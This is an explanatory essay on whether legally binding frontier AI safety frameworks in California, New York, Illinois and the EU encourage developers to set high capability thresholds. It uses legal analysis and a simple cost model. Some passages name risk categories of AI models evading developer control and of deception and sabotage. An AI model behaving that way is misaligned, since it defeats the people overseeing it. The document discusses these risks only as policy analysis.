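# Do legally binding AI safety frameworks push developers to set capability thresholds high?

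## What are capability thresholds, and which laws now hold developers to them?

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. Most of these companies publish a safety framework, a document on how the company assesses and manages severe risks from its frontier models. A typical framework is built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will add safeguards, review or restrictions.

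Safety frameworks began as company policies. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since made parts of them legally binding, but they let developers set most of the thresholds. A company that must follow its own framework but can write it largely as it likes could have a reason to set thresholds that its models will rarely reach. Whether it has one depends partly on what the laws require.

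### How a threshold works

For example, a developer's framework might set a threshold at the point where a model can significantly help a person with a basic science education make a biological weapon. Few people have the skills to produce and spread a dangerous pathogen, which keeps everyone else safer, and a chatbot that could coach a novice through the hard steps would weaken that protection. The developer tests each new model against the threshold. Biologists may question the model, or researchers may check whether volunteers plan laboratory work better with the model than with a search engine alone. If the model seems to have reached the threshold, the developer has promised to add safeguards.

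Usually that means both misuse filters and better security for the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and are in effect the model itself. Misuse filters scan what users type and what the model answers, and block exchanges about weapons. They can't stop a thief who copies the weights and runs the model on other machines, so a developer that relies on filters also has to guard the weights. Anthropic adopted both kinds of safeguard for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for help with such weapons. However, filters turn away some legitimate biologists and use computing power, and tight security slows down a company's own researchers.

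The wording of a threshold affects how soon a developer has to act. For the same danger, a developer could set the threshold at "more help than a search engine gives", which a current model may well exceed, or at "takes a novice from start to finish with no expert involved", which might be years away. A company that chose the search-engine wording might have to pay for filters and security now. A threshold constrains a developer if models are likely to cross it soon and crossing it requires something costly. Both conditions are necessary, so a low threshold that triggers only an internal memo doesn't constrain the developer.

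Many frameworks set several ranked thresholds, called risk tiers, within one risk category, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at Oxford University, describes tiers as a way to simplify risk management, since each has its own required safeguards and nobody has to work out from scratch how to respond to a given result. The group also points out that stating which level of risk is unacceptable forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. In most frameworks, the developer's own staff make that decision.

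### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

The practice is only a few years old. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. That same month, ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, urged other companies to write similar policies. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

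Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, and to set thresholds at which they would regard a severe risk as intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But the companies were to set the thresholds themselves, and the commitments carried no penalty for breaking them.

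Legislators therefore had an existing practice to build on. In the findings that open California's law, the legislature calls publishing frameworks an industry best practice that the major developers had already adopted voluntarily. It complains that not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient.

### California: the duty to follow one's own framework

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The state legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it.

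AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, shows that the law's main duties reach few companies. Only "large frontier developers" need a framework. These are companies that train frontier models and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about new models, report serious incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

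"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
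- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The list does not include mass manipulation of opinion. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from sources other than an AI model. This exclusion resembles the comparison with a search engine in the biological example.

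The act mainly requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. These thresholds may have several tiers. Other matters include applying safeguards based on those assessments, using outside assessors, protecting unreleased weights, and managing risks from the company's internal use of its models.

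SB 53 requires a developer to describe its own approach. The act does not set a level of ability at which safeguards become compulsory, a test for measuring ability, or any particular safeguard. In the biological example, either the search-engine wording or the start-to-finish wording would meet the requirement to describe a threshold. The description is legally binding because the developer must "comply with" what it publishes. Suppose a developer publishes the lower threshold and promises misuse filters for models above it. If it then finds that a model has crossed the threshold and releases it without filters, it breaks the law, even though SB 53 does not mention filters. A competitor that published the higher threshold could release an equally capable model without filters and still comply.

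The act comes with a set of deadlines:

- The developer reviews its framework at least once a year and updates it as appropriate.
- After a material change, it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- Before or at the same time as it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it publishes a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
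- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- It reports critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

The rule on material changes bears most directly on thresholds. No official has to approve a change, and the act sets no standard for an adequate justification, so the check on a weaker threshold is publicity. The 30 days also give the developer time to apply a new threshold before the public has read it. The developer would struggle to keep the change secret for long, because the report that accompanies a model's release has to summarise the assessments and other steps taken under the framework. A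 developer that left an old framework online while following a looser one could also violate the ban on misleading statements.

Under that ban, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large one also may not mislead about whether it is following its framework. The act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, but it has no matching defence for a company that fails to do what its framework promises. A precise promise is therefore legally riskier than a vague one. A developer that commits to a specific security measure and honestly tries but fails to put it in place is still out of compliance, although the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

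The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state Attorney General can sue for it. A company counts as large only if its revenue exceeded $500 million the previous year, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue, and far less for the biggest developers. The act has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether keeping a model on the market for months without a promised safeguard is one violation or many. If the Attorney General counted each day as a violation, the possible penalty would be much larger.

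Outsiders may also struggle to spot a violation, because a developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation if they tell the Attorney General about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the act. A company that breaks its own framework violates the act.

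### The European Union: tiers that must be measurable

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act legally obliges providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The EU Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a company may sign the Code or meet the Act's requirements by some other route. Meta declined to sign in July 2025. Regulators enforce the Act rather than the Code, and adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

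The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Code's drafters nevertheless assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the chapter on severe risks, according to the chairs' statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text.

That chapter leaves companies less room than SB 53 in their choice of risk categories. Every signatory must cover four specified systemic risks:

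- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, including the case where a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors;
- loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions.

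Signatories of the European Code must also use a structured process to look for further systemic risks. The clearest difference from California is that the Code requires a signatory's framework to cover manipulation, while SB 53 does not.

For each of the four risks, the signatory then defines risk tiers. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires these tiers to be appropriate, measurable and defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. The signatory's framework must outline the safeguards each tier would require. It must also justify why using the tiers keeps risk acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as tests that underestimate a model's capabilities.

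Under the rule about an unreached tier, a developer whose model reaches the top tier must define a new one above it. The rule does not limit how high that new tier may be, so a signatory could set it well beyond anything its models will do in the next five years and still meet this particular requirement.

Other provisions make such a choice harder to defend. Signatories have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and give the assumptions behind the estimate. If a developer sets the next tier very high, the estimated date will be distant, and the European AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, can read and question it. The tiers also have to be "appropriate", a requirement a regulator could cite in challenging them, though the word is vague and will mean little until someone applies it to a real framework.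 METR (formerly ARC Evals) has published a template with sample wording. Its example for cyber offence starts from a model that can autonomously execute cyberattacks, and METR notes that the Code does not prescribe this language.

A signatory uses its tiers to help decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable under its own criteria, and may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it determines that they are. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon will not be, it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess the risks again. A signatory may still release a model that has reached a tier if it concludes that its safeguards have brought the risk back to an acceptable level.

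Signatories largely choose their own safeguards against misuse. The Code gives examples, such as filtering inputs and outputs, training a model to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users, and it requires that the chosen measures be appropriate and withstand attempts to defeat them. Its security requirements are more specific. Signatories must protect their models against insiders and against outside groups comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. For unreleased weights, the Code lists measures such as a registry of every device that stores them and strong encryption, and a signatory that departs from the list must achieve the same objectives by other means. These duties apply even if a model has not reached a tier that the developer has defined, although companies may phase measures in as models grow more capable,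 and models weaker than one already free to download are exempt. A European signatory therefore cannot avoid weight security altogether by setting a high threshold, as a developer in California might.

Developers can still move a tier after setting it, but they must promptly explain the change to a regulator. Signatories may update their frameworks "as appropriate", provided that the result is still at least state of the art. They must include a changelog explaining how and why the text changed, and give the AI Office the unredacted version within five business days of final internal approval. They must also reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think them inadequate. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but argues that criteria set in advance prevent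 them from adjusting their tolerance flexibly before a release. This slightly overstates the constraint, since providers can update those criteria. The public may see less than in California, because signatories need to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

The Commission has been able to enforce the providers' duties only since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, several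 hundred times the Californian maximum for a single violation.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the act close to SB 53. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) lists the main terms of the deal: a $500 million revenue test in place of one based on computing costs, lower penalties, and an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. When Hochul signed the bill in December, her office gave the new maximum penalties as $1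 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

From 1 January 2027, New York will require large developers to implement, publish and adhere to a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The main difference from California is that New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules as well as enforce them. California's Attorney General can take a developer to court for breaking its framework, but SB 53 gives no agency the power to write rules on what a framework must contain. New York therefore looks the most likely of the three states to shape thresholds without passing a new law.

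Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three state laws very similar in scope and substance, with the one large exception that Illinois requires outside audits. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028.

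From then on, a large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. The audit covers the developer's internal controls and its substantial compliance with the act. The developer must post a summary of the findings and a redacted report, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. This should make it easier to find developers that don't follow their own frameworks, but it does less to prevent weak frameworks. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor could therefore certify full compliance with a framework even if its thresholds are so high that no model will reach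 them for a decade.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an October report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three states' laws and identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their common themes. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the laws a de facto national standard, since the developers of the most advanced models will operate in these states anyway. The federal government could still disrupt that standard. The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. But Congress had stalled on a federal law as of June, according to Levy's Associated Press article *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

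### Legally binding and constraining are different things

A duty is legally binding if a public authority can enforce it. Whether a threshold constrains a developer depends on how high it is set and what it triggers. When Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, SB 53 was still a bill before the California legislature and the European duties had not begun to apply, so the threshold constrained the company without being legally binding. A large developer in California today could be in the opposite position, with a legal duty to follow a framework whose thresholds are far above anything its models can do. Even if the Attorney General enforced the whole framework, it would barely constrain the developer.

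SB 53 makes a developer's framework legally binding but lets the developer decide whether any threshold in it is constraining. The two other state laws take the same approach. The European rules go somewhat further. They make some risk categories compulsory, impose some security duties that apply below any tier, and allow a regulator to object, but each signatory still proposes the level of each tier.

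| Regime | Who chooses the threshold? | Who chooses the risk categories? | Who chooses the safeguards? | Who may change them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | The developer | The statute defines catastrophic risk; the developer may add categories | The developer | The developer, which must publish a material change and a justification within 30 days; only the legislature can change the definition of catastrophic risk |
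| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from 1 January 2027) | The developer, subject to any rules from the Department of Financial Services | The statute, on lines close to California's | The developer, subject to any such rules | The developer for its framework; the department through rules; the legislature for the statute |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028) | The developer | The statute, on lines close to California's | The developer; an outside auditor checks compliance every year | The developer for its framework; the legislature for the statute |
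| EU AI Act, for signatories of the Code of Practice (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | The signatory, which must justify measurable tiers and include one that the model has not reached | The Code fixes four; the signatory must look for others | The signatory for misuse safeguards; the Code sets minimum aims for security | The signatory, which must explain each update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it; the Commission can require corrective measures |

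## Why might a legal duty to follow one's own framework push thresholds up?

When a company writes its own safety promises, fining it for breaking them gives it a reason to promise less. The developer in the earlier example promised misuse filters for models above the search-engine threshold. Before 2026, releasing such a model without filters meant bad press and perhaps angry employees. Now California's Attorney General can also sue. The developer could avoid a lawsuit by keeping its promise, but it could also raise the threshold so that its next few models fall below it.

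The expected penalty wasn't quite zero before SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, a legal commentary, argues that the agency could enforce AI companies' voluntary commitments this way. The agency judges a statement by the overall message an ordinary consumer would take from it, so hedged wording gives only partial protection. SB 53 added a penalty aimed specifically at safety frameworks.

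Few people have made the whole argument in print. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) comes close in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It points out that a company could comply by saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. However, ARI objects that the law permits weak promises, not that it causes them.

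Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, comes closest to describing the incentive first-hand. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had thought, as many critics do, that any loosening of the policy was dishonourable. He is talking about reputation, since no law enforced the policy when Anthropic adopted it in 2023. But the same reasoning applies to legal duties, because careful authors promise less when a promise is hard to withdraw, and the risk of a fine gives them another reason to do so.

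The policy researcher Miles Brundage writes in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that governing frontier AI takes safety standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that companies do follow them. He would like Congress to fine companies that violate a specific set of standards. SB 53 includes a fine, and its reports and whistleblower protections supply some evidence, but unusually, each company writes its own standard. The fine can therefore lead a company to change its standard as well as its behaviour.

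### Ways to promise less

A company can raise a threshold openly or add conditions to it. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, notes that Meta's framework at the time required safeguards only once a model had every ability a given attack would need. A model that could help with nine of ten steps would have stayed below the threshold.

Vaguer wording lets a company leave its threshold where it is and argue later about what it meant. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most frameworks hedged their commitments to pause with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The group said GPT-5.3-Codex had reached OpenAI's "high" threshold for cybersecurity, but OpenAI had released it without the safeguards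 against deception and sabotage that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". The framework dated from April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the law can't explain the unclear wording, but it does make such wording more useful to a company that has to defend itself.

Developers can also have innocent reasons for being vague. *The current state of RSPs*, a forum post, argues that nobody knows how to design good tests for dangerous abilities far in advance, or which safeguards will be enough. It proposes a "LeCun test", apparently named after the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who is sceptical of such risks. The test is whether a policy would still work if another developer adopted it and put someone who thinks the dangers are mostly nonsense in charge of it. According to the post, nobody knows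 how to write a policy that would pass without making it extremely conservative. A company that expects a court to read its framework literally faces a similar problem, and might choose vague wording even if it fully intended to be careful.

Dropping a risk category removes its threshold. Companies have the most freedom to do this for risks that the law doesn't name, such as mass manipulation under California's law.

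A company can also keep a threshold but weaken what happens when a model crosses it, for example by requiring a report instead of a pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes companies that leave their safeguards undefined until the dangerous ability appears, and a company can hardly violate a commitment to safeguards it hasn't yet defined.

Finally, a framework can include a competitor clause, under which a company may decide to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* names six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose frameworks indicate that they consider how much risk their models add to what competitors' models already pose. Such a clause matters legally because a company that uses it is still following its framework.

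A company may also leave its framework alone and apply it leniently, which a comparison of old and new versions would not reveal. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that setting risk limits in advance stops companies from deciding afterwards that whatever risk they have found is acceptable, but warns that it also increases the incentive to produce low estimates. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) makes a similar point about Anthropic's earlier policy, under which crossing a high threshold could have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause. That gave the company a reason not to declare the threshold crossed, and Karnofsky says he felt this pressure himself. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites Jonas Schuett's related argument that the high cost of pausing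 encourages superficial compliance.

### A simple model

A small calculation shows when a fine would change a developer's choice. Suppose a developer can publish either a low threshold or a high one. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer does whichever is cheaper: it adds the safeguards, or it ignores its promise. Ignoring the promise costs it some reputation plus the expected fine, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A high threshold saves money because models are less likely to cross it:

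saving = (chance of crossing the low threshold − chance of crossing the high one) × the smaller of (cost of safeguards) and (reputational loss + expected fine)

The developer then compares this saving with the cost of publishing a visibly lax threshold, such as criticism from customers, staff and politicians.

These figures are made up for illustration. Safeguards cost $300 million, and ignoring a crossed threshold costs $50 million in reputational damage. The chance of crossing is 80 percent for the low threshold and 20 percent for the high one. Publishing the high threshold costs $60 million.

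| Expected fine ($ million) | Cost of ignoring a crossed threshold ($ million) | Saving from the high threshold ($ million) | Which threshold is cheaper overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.6 × 50 = 30 | Low |
| 0.3 | 50.3 | 0.6 × 50.3 = 30.18 | Low |
| 180 | 230 | 0.6 × 230 = 138 | High |

A developer with a 30 percent chance of paying California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, faces an expected fine of $0.3 million, which hardly affects the choice in this example. The European maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is roughly $600 million, ignoring the exchange rate. The same 30 percent chance then gives an expected fine of $180 million, which is enough to reverse the choice because the switch happens once the expected fine passes $50 million.

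With no fine or a tiny one, the developer publishes the low threshold but ignores it when a model crosses it, because ignoring it costs $50 million and following it costs $300 million. The framework looks strict but has no effect. With an expected fine of $180 million, the developer publishes the high threshold and would still ignore it if a model crossed it, because ignoring it would cost $230 million, which is less than the $300 million cost of following it. The framework is weaker, and the public gains no safeguards in return.

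Adding the safeguards is cheaper than risking the fine only if the expected fine exceeds $250 million. But a developer facing a fine that large will already have chosen the high threshold, so it adds safeguards in only 20 percent of cases. If the law had set the threshold at the low level instead of leaving the choice to the developer, the same fine would have led to safeguards in 80 percent of cases.

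The fine changes the calculation only for companies that would otherwise break their promises. Suppose breaking its promise would cost a company $400 million in lost reputation. The company would add the safeguards after a model crossed the threshold even without a fine, so a high threshold would save it $180 million either way. It therefore had a reason to choose a high threshold before any law, unless publishing one would also badly damage its reputation.

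Some companies have kept their voluntary safety promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in that situation, although no law required it. Either breaking its promise would have been worse for the company than adding the safeguards, or its staff wanted the safeguards for their own sake, a motive that the model of developers' incentives leaves out.

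The real amounts are unknown, but whatever they are, a larger expected fine never makes a high threshold less attractive as long as the other costs stay the same. The best objections to the incentive argument are therefore reasons to think the law changes those costs too.

### What pushes the other way

A developer that publishes a lax threshold also risks embarrassment. Because SB 53 makes frameworks public, journalists, customers and rivals can compare them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned, argues that greater transparency can advance accountability and competition, especially if independent experts verify what companies say. Karnofsky similarly thinks that if the risk reports Anthropic now publishes are good, other companies that commit to such reports will feel pressure to match them. He adds that the amount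 of pressure depends on how worried people are about AI.

Different companies' thresholds are hard to compare. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the cyber thresholds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published in 2025. OpenAI defined its threshold by what a model could do, while Google DeepMind used how much extra harm the model would cause. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, and an outsider couldn't easily tell which company was stricter. Companies also often use private tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. If nobody can tell that a threshold is lax, a company has little to lose by publishing it.

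The duty to justify material changes applies only to changes, so a company that starts with a high threshold never has to explain why it didn't choose a lower one. The duty should also make it more embarrassing to loosen a framework later, which might discourage companies from setting low thresholds in the first place. A company that would like to try a low threshold for a year knows that it may later have to explain publicly why it is abandoning that threshold.

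Going back on safety commitments already damaged companies' reputations before the law penalized it. In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. In the post itself, Karnofsky says "we can revise anytime" is a poor description of what happened, because he began pushing for the new version in February 2025 and needed a year of work to get it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary from April 2026, accepts that the old policy was unworkable but argues that Anthropic should still face consequences for going back on it. It also argues that commitments had been very good for safety when companies could break them but would face consequences for doing so. Such consequences discourage companies from loosening old promises but also make them more careful about new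 ones, as Karnofsky's remark about a less ambitious first version shows.

Staff also make it harder for a company to weaken its framework. Some people say they chose to work at Anthropic partly because of its safety commitments, and a company that weakens its framework may lose such people or find it harder to recruit them. SB 53 gives those who stay more power. It requires large developers to create anonymous reporting channels, and it protects safety staff who report violations or a substantial danger of catastrophe (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found whistleblower protections in most of the frontier AI rules it compared, though not in New York's.

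Whistleblowers can strengthen or weaken this incentive. When an employee reports a broken promise, the company is more likely to pay a fine, which in the model gives it more reason to promise less. But reports of dangers that the framework allows make a lax threshold riskier. Protecting reports of danger is therefore more useful for keeping thresholds low, though the protection covers only substantial and specific dangers of catastrophe.

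Lawsuits by victims could matter more than fines. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford explains that a negligence claim can be based on industry practice, which often grows out of voluntary commitments. If most developers filter questions about pathogens and one doesn't, a court might decide after an attack that the one without a filter was careless. He cites the legal scholars van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who argue that AI companies can already be held responsible under existing tort law. Damages don't depend on what the company promised, so a high threshold offers little protection against them. In discussing SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, the legal research institute LawAI similarly favoured making developers pay for the harm they cause, so that they ask what would make their systems safe instead of which requirements they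 must meet to satisfy the Attorney General.

But a negligence claim generally requires someone to suffer harm and to show that the developer's carelessness caused it. A company may give little weight to a disaster that seems unlikely, or that would bankrupt it anyway. And if every developer raises its thresholds, a court would be comparing each one with a weaker industry practice.

Companies may also fear that lax frameworks will lead to stricter laws. Zhang and colleagues treat Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its commitment to pause as evidence for putting such commitments into law, and ARI wants federal agencies to be able to set standards that companies must meet. But this fear gives a single company only a fairly weak reason to avoid loosening its framework, because a stricter law would apply to the whole industry, while the company would keep all of the savings from loosening.

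### Why a mandate could make strict promises easier to keep

Anthropic (2025) predicted the opposite of the incentive argument when it endorsed SB 53. It wrote that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that the law would have them compete on equal terms.

The idea is plausible because safeguards lose a company more customers when its rivals do without them. Legitimate biologists who are turned away by one chatbot's filters, for example, will switch to another unless every chatbot has the same filters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports a concern from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

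In the model, a developer's choice of threshold can depend on whether its rivals have the same safeguards. Suppose that $220 million of the $300 million cost of safeguards is business lost to rivals that don't have them. If the rivals add the same safeguards, the cost falls to $80 million. With an expected fine of $180 million, ignoring its promise would cost the developer $230 million, so it would now rather add the safeguards. A high threshold would save it only 0.6 × 80 = $48 million, less than the $60 million cost of looking lax, so it publishes the low threshold and follows it.

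If the rivals have chosen high thresholds and are not adding safeguards, the cost stays at $300 million and the developer does better by choosing a high threshold too. The same law and fine can therefore lead to an industry where everyone is strict or one where everyone is lax, because each company's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

SB 53 does little to settle which of these happens. A rival has to follow only its own framework, which may have a much higher threshold, and smaller rivals don't need a framework. Anthropic described a playing field "where disclosure is mandatory", but mandatory disclosure doesn't make safeguards equal. California's fine is also too small in this example. Even with the cost of safeguards down to $80 million, ignoring the promise would be cheaper, at $50.3 million.

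Several writers who want law to relieve competitive pressure therefore ask for more than a duty to follow one's own framework. Ayobami argues that an enforceable regime would reduce the pressure to dismiss safety concerns, but the regime he proposes has standard thresholds and risk categories, with fixed responses to each level of risk. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them, arguing that without these, one company's weaker threshold puts pressure on others to match it. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a forum post, attributes the weakening of voluntary policies to a failure of coordination and says that more transparency won't fix it. It calls for outside standards and an authority that can block a release.

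Some companies may want stricter rules for their rivals for less admirable reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI said that California's law should go further, although it had lobbied against the legislation the year before. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought the request might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. A company with this motive could still support a high common standard, particularly if it had already paid for the safeguards.

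Karnofsky doubts companies could reach the strict outcome on their own. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, and he doesn't regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. If he is right, mutual assurances would not be enough, and the case for a common legal standard is stronger.

### What each explanation predicts

If frameworks have become weaker since 2025, the law is only one possible cause. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, attributes the weakening to competition, since any company that slows down loses ground to those that don't. Williams and Freund add that companies copy one another, and worry that others will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Karnofsky describes the revision mainly as learning from design flaws. The law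 may also have had very little effect, which is what the model predicts given California's small fine.

These explanations lead to different predictions, partly because a developer can publish both a compliance framework, which it designates as meeting its legal duty, and a voluntary framework, which it presents as its own policy. Anthropic, for example, has published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

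| Explanation | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The legal duty makes companies promise less | Companies loosen promises around the time a duty becomes enforceable, and most where expected fines are largest. Compliance frameworks are vaguer or less demanding than voluntary ones. | Loosening began well before the laws, or is just as common among developers that the laws don't cover. |
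| Competition and imitation make companies promise less | Companies loosen promises when rivals catch up, when rivals loosen theirs, or when a model nears an expensive threshold. Voluntary frameworks weaken too, and competitor clauses spread. | Loosening follows legal deadlines even where competition has not changed. |
| Companies are learning what works | Companies drop requirements that proved unachievable or useless, keep safeguards that work, and make their remaining promises more specific. | Companies drop promises that they could have kept cheaply. |
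| The law makes strict promises easier to keep | Thresholds stay put or fall once the law applies. Companies with weak frameworks catch up, and competitor clauses become rarer. | Strict frameworks weaken after the law takes effect. |
| The law has little effect | Weak frameworks stay weak, and revisions show no pattern around legal dates. | Frameworks change sharply around those dates, in either direction. |

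Timing alone is weak evidence of the laws' effect, because models became more capable and competition continued during the same months in which the laws took effect. Comparing two documents from the same company is more useful, because the company's rivals and models are the same for both. If the company makes a demanding promise in its voluntary framework but leaves it out of its compliance framework, fear of enforcement is a better explanation than competition, though the company might also have left the promise out because the law doesn't require it.

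## Have developers raised or loosened their thresholds?

Developers have moved their thresholds in both directions since early 2025. Anthropic raised its threshold for AI research, and Google DeepMind removed the numbers from two of its thresholds. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept the biological threshold from the earlier example, which a model reaches when it can significantly help a novice make a weapon. Both companies added safeguards when they could not rule out that a model had reached it.

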